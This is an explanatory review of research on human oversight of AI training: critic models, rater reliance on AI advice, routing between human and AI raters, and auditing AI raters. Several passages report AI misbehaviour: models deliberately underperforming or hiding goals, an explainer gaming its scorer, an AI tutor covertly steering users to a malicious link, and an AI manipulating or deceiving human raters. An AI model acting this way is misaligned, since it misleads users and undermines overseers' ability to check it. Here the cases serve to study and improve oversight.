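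Another answer is to report a fault only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer designed on this principle. The value of showing a comment is

P(correct) × time saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real bug saves ten minutes, checking a comment takes two, and a false alarm wastes another three. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 38% chance of being correct, so the reviewer should report only the first two faults in the table. If no person has to read the comments and a false alarm wastes only one minute, the threshold drops to about 9%, and the reviewer should report all four.

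Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend different designs for different uses. A review tool for programmers should raise few false alarms, or they will stop using it. Automated checks during training can raise more false alarms, because missing a mistake matters more there. A critic that advises raters has to avoid both false alarms and missed mistakes, since raters must check every comment and any fault they miss goes into the training data.

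More information can reduce both missed flaws and false alarms. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues let it read the whole code repository and run programs than when it saw only the changed lines. Similarly, a medical critic that could read the full conversation and search a drug database should miss fewer drug interactions and invent fewer.

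### Critics in use

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. OpenAI's own programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that they found many of the comments worth acting on, but a programmer can accept a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

The reviewer also checks code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Comments on code written entirely by Codex led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, though they note that the two kinds of code may differ. In a separate test on known bugs, giving the reviewer less computing power reduced its performance more on the model's code than on human code.

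*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial that also used a critic in scientific publishing. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, a language model with web search and coding tools wrote all its reviews in less than a day. On published papers with planted errors, the full system caught significantly more errors than the language model alone. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the system had trouble separating serious problems from minor ones, and its reviews were longer than readers wanted.

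Two studies with human participants from late 2026 differ on how much AI-era tools help people judge. *ExCritique* (2026) tested an interactive display for checking large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short, timed task, participants identified more faulty explanations with the display than with a simpler tool.

The larger study, by Shi and colleagues, tested assistants that suggested answers instead of criticising them. One assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other, based on Google's Gemini, divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The combined accuracy of three raters was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three suggestions and 64.5% with the divided task. Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and Gemini alone about 63.4%.

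Raters with suggestions from Sonnet did slightly worse than raters alone or Sonnet alone, and raters with help from Gemini did only slightly better than raters alone or Gemini alone. The assistants were at a disadvantage on two of the eight datasets because they could not search the web and the standalone models could. But the averages don't show that raters also relied too much on the assistants, correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had help.

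### Assistants that study the model itself

A critic examines one answer at a time. The specialised oversight assistants that Steinhardt wants would also investigate the model that wrote the answer. The argument for training them is that many questions about a model are hard to answer, but the answers are easy to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm may take thousands of attempts, but another model can usually recognise such a reply. Transluce has used such a model's judgements as the reward signal for training an assistant to find more of these prompts.

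Explaining a model's neurons is another such task. A neuron is a unit inside the model that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. An explainer looks at passages that strongly activate one neuron and writes a short description, such as "names of painkillers". A second model uses only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores. The same test can score descriptions written by people, so human and AI explainers can be compared.

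In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4's explanations scored worse than people's, and the vast majority scored poorly. By October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues had trained a much smaller model whose descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's, as reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The model was cheap enough to run that they published a description of every neuron in one version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

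The small explainer also did better than GPT-4, which Steinhardt takes as evidence that a model can become good at oversight without becoming more capable in general. CriticGPT provides some support for this. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching its rate of catching planted bugs without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much computation in the initial training.

An explainer can raise its score by learning to write descriptions that suit the model making the predictions, whether or not they inform a person. Steinhardt thinks this probably happens to some extent, although the higher-scoring descriptions also seemed better when the team checked some by hand. A high score shows that a description predicts what a neuron does, but not that someone who reads it will understand the whole model better or judge its answers more accurately.

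Current plans are more ambitious. Steinhardt (2026), in the talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, wants assistants that can detect where a model deliberately underperforms, whether it has a goal it would deny if asked, and whether its written reasoning produces its answer or only justifies it afterwards. *Foundation Models for Oversight* outlines an assistant that would turn a plain-language question into a Python program and generate data to fit it. A person could then run the program and examine the results instead of taking the assistant's word for them.

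These assistants will be harder to score than neuron explainers because nobody has a list of a model's hidden goals to check their findings against. Researchers could extend the idea of planted bugs by training a model to have a secret goal and testing whether people find it more often with the assistant. The more immediate benefit for the reward signal may be better coverage. An assistant that finds prompts on which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can give raters cases they would otherwise rarely see.

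## When raters trust an assistant too much or too little

If an assistant says answer A is safe because it says to take the ibuprofen with food, a rater who would have spotted the danger on her own may choose A. She may also choose A if the assistant correctly warns her about bleeding but she dismisses the warning as typical chatbot caution. Researchers call following an assistant that is wrong over-reliance, and ignoring one that is right under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

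### How to measure reliance

A wrong verdict after wrong advice doesn't prove over-reliance, because the rater might have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed way to handle this. Ten of the studies counted every such case as over-reliance. Ten others counted only cases in which the person and the AI had disagreed at first. People in those studies answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again, which gives two measures:

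- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep the right answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a rater makes 100 comparisons. On 20 of them she starts out wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 15. On another 10 she starts out right and the AI is wrong, and she switches on 6. Her relative AI reliance is 75% (15 of 20) and her relative self-reliance is 40% (4 of 10). She ends up with 9 more correct answers than she had alone, even though she gave up most of the answers that could have corrected the AI.

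Jain and colleagues instead compared separate groups of raters, some with an assistant's help and some without. They count it as over-reliance when assisted raters are less accurate than unassisted ones on items the assistant gets wrong. They count any mistake assisted raters make on an item the assistant gets right as under-reliance.

### Why the average can hide the harm

If the assistant is right on a fraction a of the items, and raters with its help are right on a fraction R of those items and a fraction W of the others, then

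accuracy with help = a · R + (1 − a) · W

Useful advice raises raters' accuracy when the assistant is right, but over-reliance lowers it when the assistant is wrong, so the two effects can cancel. Bridgers warned in her 2024 talk that a promising average gain can hide the fact that raters do worse than they would alone whenever the assistant is wrong.

In an October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet were 7.3 points more accurate on the items Sonnet got right when it worked alone. On the items it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Because Sonnet was right about 65% of the time, these effects added 4.8 points to overall accuracy and subtracted 5.6, a net change of less than one point. Help from Gemini raised overall accuracy by two points, but accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The team treats these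 comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

Offering raters several answers did not make them choose more critically. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying AI systems and 16% of the time on questions about emotional conversations. The Gemini assistant was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of each task to the rater, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

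A fall in W harms training more than the same number of random mistakes, because raters who use the assistant all see the same wrong advice and tend to make the same mistakes.

### The fact-checking experiment

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues used a fact-checking assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. The assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

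The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for single human raters and 80.6% for their majority votes. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the majority vote's 71.3%.

The team therefore tried hybridization, which sends each item to the AI rater or to humans, depending on which is likely to be more accurate. When people judged those 280 sentences and the AI judged the other 1,638, accuracy rose to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly than with the AI alone. This is an example of complementarity, in which people and AI together judge better than either does alone. The team chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which it measured the gain, which probably inflates it slightly. Still, hybridization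 also beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs below 0.74.

Next, the team tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. This was a severe test because the fact-checker was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was assisting. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, worked with different parts of the fact-checker's report or with no help. In the table, "no clear change" means the difference from unaided raters was not statistically significant.

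| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change (68.7%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (73.3%) | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict (two versions) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
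| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No clear change (69.8%) | Better (86%) | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change (64.9%) | No clear change | No clear change |

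One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the split between the last two columns is consistent only with a value of 67.3%. The figure of about 45% follows from the other numbers in its row.

Only search results with quoted evidence improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have stayed useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

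The difference matters more if a developer combines several raters' judgments. Suppose five people judge each sentence independently, and all the sentences the AI gets wrong are equally hard. If each person is right 61.5% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. Voting would correct many of the mistakes unaided people make, but it would make the ones that came from the assistant more common.

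Other safeguards did little. Every version of the assistant came with a warning that it could be misleading, and the tutorial told people to be critical of it. In a further experiment, the team offered raters a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus made unaided raters somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them just as clearly.

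The benefit of quoted evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The team compared nine kinds of help with no help, and even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without it scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. Every kind of help also slowed raters down, and search results and evidence were among the slowest, so the extra time may explain some of the gain.

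The group that saw two opposing reports had twice as much text to read as any other group. The reports didn't help its members when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them ignored the reports.

### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues combined hybridization with help for raters by collecting more judgments from people who could see the search results and quoted evidence. Majority votes on the 280 hardest sentences were now right 84.5% of the time, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Unaided hybridization had reached 89.3%, but that figure came from the first round, while this round was open to people who had taken part before.

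Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. In a later wave, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Some had learned from this task and others from other teams' fact-checking work, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. On the hardest sentences, unaided single raters were right 74.1% of the time, and quoted evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Raters who saw the whole report, with its verdict and confidence score, did significantly worse than unaided raters, at 70.0%.

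Hybridization still worked in this wave, reaching 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice therefore probably explains much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, and the lasting benefit came mostly from sending the right sentences to people.

### The trouble with one fixed interface

A developer who tested these displays on new raters and kept the best one for a year would have ended up with a display that slowed raters down without making them more accurate. If the developer had instead chosen the full report, perhaps because raters found it reassuring, it would have been harming their work by the last wave.

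Quoted evidence is the safer default of the two, but the best display also depends on the items. Where the AI was more confident, some of the more leading displays did better than evidence alone, but this didn't help the final system because the AI by itself did better still on those items. Jain and colleagues conclude that the conditions for complementarity keep changing and that developers will have to keep adjusting both the display and the cut-off. To check whether the assistance still helps, developers could simply switch it off for a small random share of items with known answers. How far the gains carry over to other tasks is also uncertain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that showing two candidate answers brought no significant benefit when the AI was wrong.

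A rating page could also adapt to how much each rater currently trusts the assistant. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested assistants that do this. Giving reasons for the assistant's advice when trust was low reduced under-reliance, and giving reasons against it when trust was high reduced over-reliance. The two adjustments did not interfere with each other. But a rating page would need a good running estimate of each rater's trust, and if a rater's doubts are justified, it is risky for the assistant to respond by arguing harder.

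### Deciding before seeing the advice

Interface researchers have also tried to make people think harder about advice through "cognitive forcing". The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses interrupt snap judgments, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). On a rating page, the simplest version hides the assistant's opinion until the rater has chosen an answer.

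Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this version and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

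| Correctly chose the ingredient to remove | All meals | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think harder more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the others fell from about 72% to 67%, because people rejected some good advice along with the bad. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the study gives no particular reason to prefer making people decide first over making them wait.

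People found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A developer who chooses the rating page that raters prefer may therefore choose the one that encourages the most over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved performance on the full task, which included finding the best replacement, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

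Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that have improved reliance. Those with no effect include several common kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty. But 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, particularly among people who least enjoy effortful thinking.

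On the warfarin question, a rater who has to decide first must read most of the 1,600 words before a critic can direct her to the sixth paragraph, so she loses much of the time the critic could have saved her. But the developer gets both her independent verdict and her revised one, and can compare them on every item with a known answer to measure whether the advice is helping. A developer could ask for both verdicts on a sample of items and show the advice immediately on the rest.

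Having raters judge before they see an AI's advice may also keep them willing to say they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who see AI advice are less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing, but still less so than people who saw no advice. Raters may therefore rarely use an "I can't tell" button on a page that also shows an AI's opinion.

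### Making advice cheap to check

People may follow advice blindly because checking it takes too much work. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This would help explain the fact-checking results, since a quotation from a reliable website is quick to compare with a claim, but a paragraph of reasoning can take as long to check as the claim itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly cites work in which people over-relied less on answers that listed their sources.

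A legal experiment shows that an assistant can recommend a decision and still help reviewers if the evidence is easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for courts that handle debt claims that the debtor has not answered. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each case and must check more than a dozen legal requirements. A case file averages about 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant recommends a decision and highlights the relevant passage or table in the original documents.

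In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Students sometimes relied too much on wrong recommendations, but the gains from correct ones outweighed the harm. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved a lot of searching.

The debt cases suited this design better than the fact-checking task did, because the answer was usually in the file and a reviewer could check it by reading one highlighted passage. On the open web, a quotation may be accurate and still come from a bad source or omit something important. Highlighting also does little to reveal evidence the assistant missed. If the assistant wrongly reports that a document isn't in the file, the reviewer has to search all 55 pages to discover the error.

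### Three months of oversight work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but people who supervise AI for a living do it for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for a three-month lecture period. An AI learning assistant talked to 159 students about their exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five of these conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. This is close to a rater's job, although the lecturer used the comments to change the assistant only once.

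By the sixth week, the tutors found the work repetitive, didn't know whether their comments had any effect, and felt cut off from the students. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with responses to the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
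- a way to send messages to students
- a new version of the AI assistant, with instructions based on the tutors' comments

The filter and the sharing page were the most popular changes. Tutors used the filter to find more interesting conversations, and one said that sharing created "a sense of community". Tutors also liked the inbox but wanted more frequent responses. In questionnaires, all but one tutor reported feeling more competent after the changes. However, all but one also rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less sociable, perhaps because the sharing page made them notice how little contact they had.

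The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that no page can fix this if the feedback rarely changes the system. The page also couldn't settle what counted as good behaviour. One tutor saw something as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another, and several wanted a common standard. An interface can display such a standard and show where tutors disagree, but somebody with authority over the assistant has to decide what it should do. Otherwise, contradictory comments would go into the training data however well the page worked.

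The study measured the tutors' experience, not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new page for only about three weeks. It does identify a problem that short experiments would miss. Bored raters who doubt that anyone uses their answers have little reason to check an assistant's advice carefully.

Making the work more rewarding can also make raters' judgment less independent. Several tutors valued the task for what it taught them, such as how the assistant answers students. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make the tutors' judgment depend on the system they were supposed to assess. A tutor who picks up the assistant's way of answering may also pick up its mistakes, and would then have no reason to correct them.

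## Whether human raters still add anything when AI raters are better and cheaper

A better interface makes human raters more accurate, but a developer can also replace them with AI. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per question. At that rate, having three people rate each of 100,000 items would cost roughly £220,000. An AI rater costs far less and answers faster. In this study, it was also right on 68.9% of the test questions, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people.

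Under Christiano's test of competitiveness, a safer method shouldn't cost much more than the best alternative. Human raters fail this test unless they contribute something the AI rater can't. If they don't, a better interface improves human rating, the weaker part of the system, but doesn't change the reward signal.

### Training on AI feedback

Developers already train models on AI feedback. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model compares two answers using one of the principles and gives the probability that each is better. Developers train the reward model on these probabilities instead of human ratings, and the rest of the training runs as in RLHF. In the first version, AI comparisons covered only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

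The warfarin question suits an AI rater well because the danger of combining warfarin with ibuprofen is standard medical knowledge, and a model can read all 1,600 words in the time available. The case for human raters has to depend on other kinds of questions.

### When a weaker judge can still help

A judge who is right less often can still make the whole system more accurate. Suppose an AI rater is right on 80 of 100 comparisons and a person is right on 70:

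| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 10 |

A router is a rule that decides whose answer to use on each comparison. A perfect router would get 90 comparisons right, the 80 that the AI gets right plus the 10 that only the person does. Routing helps here only because the person and the AI make different errors. If the AI also got all of the person's 70 correct comparisons right, even a perfect router would do no better than the AI alone.

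Something also has to predict who is right. A router that gave a random half of the comparisons to the person would get about 75 right, which is worse than the AI alone. Suppose the router instead sends the person the 20 comparisons on which the AI is least confident. If only the person is right on 8 of these and only the AI is right on 4, the total rises to 84. The gain over the AI alone is always

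(items sent to people that only they get right) − (items sent to people that only the AI gets right)

An interface can therefore raise people's accuracy without improving the system, which improves only if the interface helps on the items that reach people. If a new interface helps the person judge five more comparisons correctly, but the AI was already handling all five correctly, the total stays at 84.

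A similar condition applies when a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person with AI advice can outperform both the AI and a person without advice only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help her before it becomes good enough to replace her. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the combination does best. Below that range, people misuse weak advice so much that it does more harm than good, and above it, the AI does better without them.

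### What hundreds of experiments found

Most attempts to combine people and AI have not beaten the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

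People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

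This is discouraging for rating, because raters choose between options and the losses appeared in tasks of that kind. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so the results are weak evidence about routers that let the AI decide some cases alone.

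Few of those experiments used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Crowdworkers, who do much of the world's rating, gained less from AI than other participants did. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

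### A test on facts, long texts and deception

Xu and colleagues tested both routing and assistance on material closer to AI oversight, using 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. Some asked for facts or graduate-level science, some required reading a long story, and some asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a recorded conversation. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the study took its most common answer. Each question also received at least three answers from a pool of 420 people recruited online. They could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI, so the human scores may partly reflect AI help.

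The team dropped one collection on which the AI scored 98.3%, tuned its routers on part of the rest, and tested them on 952 questions. The best router scored 69.3% and the AI alone scored 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small gain, so it can't show whether the gain was real.

On 8.9% of items, people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect router could have reached about 78% accuracy. One obstacle was the AI's 19-point lead, which left few kinds of question on which people were the safer choice. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where hybridization did work, the lead was about seven points.

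The other obstacle was that the AI's confidence didn't reveal its mistakes on the deception questions, where that mattered most. On a mixed sample of 191 questions, the best measures of confidence were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On the deception questions, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

Yet people and the AI had different strengths on those questions. In one collection, an AI tutor tried to manipulate its user. People detected social tricks, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. This suggests routing items by subject instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues later tried a router based on each item's content. It caught more of the AI's mistakes than a confidence-based router, but it also overruled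 more of the AI's correct answers.

### Help on the items the AI found hardest

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. One showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. It raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

About two-thirds of the extra correct answers were on questions that the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI had not answered correctly, the improvement was not statistically significant, and people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time. The display brought people up to the AI's level mostly by giving them the AI's answers, which a developer already has.

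For the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People gave input on those where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows majority-vote accuracy for people and the AI alone, and the accuracy of these combined answers.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | Split into subtasks |
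|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

Splitting tasks worked best on factual questions, such as who won an election in the year of some other event, where people could look up each step separately. On the long stories, the method matched the AI's own score. People received almost none of those subtasks, so their work can't explain the improvement over people alone.

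The failure on deception shows how a task's purpose can get lost when the task is divided. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none of them asked whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. A prompt that kept the subtasks focused on the original question might fix this, but the example supports the worry that capability amplification depends on someone knowing how to divide the problem.

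These results come from one small model and from people without specialist training. Experts might have added more on the science questions, at a higher price. The leading models are also far more capable now than GPT-5-mini was. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues used newer models and still found that people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. But they had chosen tasks that were hard for AI, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which no router can predict.

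Routing still brought no overall benefit. The team tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test data for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports more success with a simpler task, and its method also estimates how quickly the human contribution shrinks as AI improves. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a probability x that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true. Someone who always follows the AI is then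 right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

Next, they measured V(x), the share of correct verdicts among people who had seen x. The AI should decide alone whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and people should decide the rest. When x was 0.5, the AI was only guessing, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had simply followed the number on the screen. The main reason was overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, not distrust of the AI.

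In a second experiment with 2,000 people, this division of cases reached 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided every case while seeing the AI's probability. Hiding the probability from people on the uncertain cases lowered the result only to 74.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases people should see. The experiment tested showing only a probability, and showing quoted evidence might have helped more.

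Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
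| Share of cases that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from including people, calculated before rounding, falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. In the first experiment, people took an average of 47 seconds per statement. At that speed, judging 13,900 out of 100,000 statements would take about 180 hours and produce about 400 more correct labels, which is 27 minutes of work per extra correct label. The real benefit could be even smaller, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

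### Faults that AI raters share

Those 400 labels may be more useful than you would expect from so few if they correct mistakes that the AI rater makes every time. A model in training and the model that rates it may have learned from much of the same text. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the rater will reward the mistake however many answers it rates. Xu and colleagues list such shared blind spots among the weaknesses of AI oversight.

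Shi and colleagues measured how far judges' errors overlap, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.41 between unaided people and a model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect router, which picks a correct judge for each item whenever there is one, would have scored 74.9% on the test items when choosing between the two models and 78 to 79% when choosing between people and either model. In principle, then, people were a more useful second opinion than another model. The study didn't test a model judging the output of a closely related model, where the overlap might be larger.

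AI assistance can undermine the independence of human raters. Shi and colleagues found that unaided raters correctly judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for raters using the two kinds of AI help tested. If developers keep human raters for their independence, clearer presentation and fixed tools are safer choices than an assistant that suggests answers.

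### Who decides what people want

Some questions are entirely about what people want, such as whether patients would rather have a short answer or a reassuring one. Their answers depend on people's opinions, unlike the answer to whether ibuprofen is dangerous for a patient on warfarin. Bridgers and colleagues argued in an online post that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI in a set of cases defined by human values.

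Charlie Steiner disagreed in a comment on the post. Bridgers clarified that people can be wrong about their own values, especially when rushed, but that nothing counts as a human value unless people hold it. Giving people time to deliberate and help noticing contradictions could therefore bring out better answers. Steiner accepted that people are the source of information about human values, but doubted that making them more accurate was a workable plan. People's conclusions change with the framing of a question and with what they have read, and some people may regard their snap judgments as part of who they are. Steiner would rather have AI learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

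Steiner also argued that an AI good at predicting the physical world could predict what a human committee would say about a proposal and use the prediction as feedback, so the committee would never need to meet. A real committee might be a weakness, because the AI could manipulate its members.

On this argument, developers would need fewer human judgments, but they would still need some to check whether the predictions were accurate. They would also have to trust the AI to report its predictions honestly. Bridgers and colleagues replied that a system able to predict human values perfectly might also learn to deceive, or might behave differently after training. Steiner's point about framing is harder to answer. A new rating page can change what people say about a question of values, and developers have no answer key to check whether the change is an improvement.

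### From rating to writing rules and auditing

People could also give up routine rating and do work that takes fewer but more careful judgments, such as writing the principles that an AI rater follows. Bridgers suggested one way to do this. Selected people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI would turn their answers into a draft, with examples of how it would act on them. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted one another. An interface for this work would have to show the consequences of a rule, which a page with two answers and a button can't do.

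Having humans audit an AI rater costs much less than having them replace it. If the rater is right about 90% of the time, checking around 860 random items estimates its accuracy to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The required sample is the same size whether the AI has rated 100,000 items or 100 million. The human share of the cost therefore falls towards zero as training grows, which is what Christiano's test of competitiveness requires.

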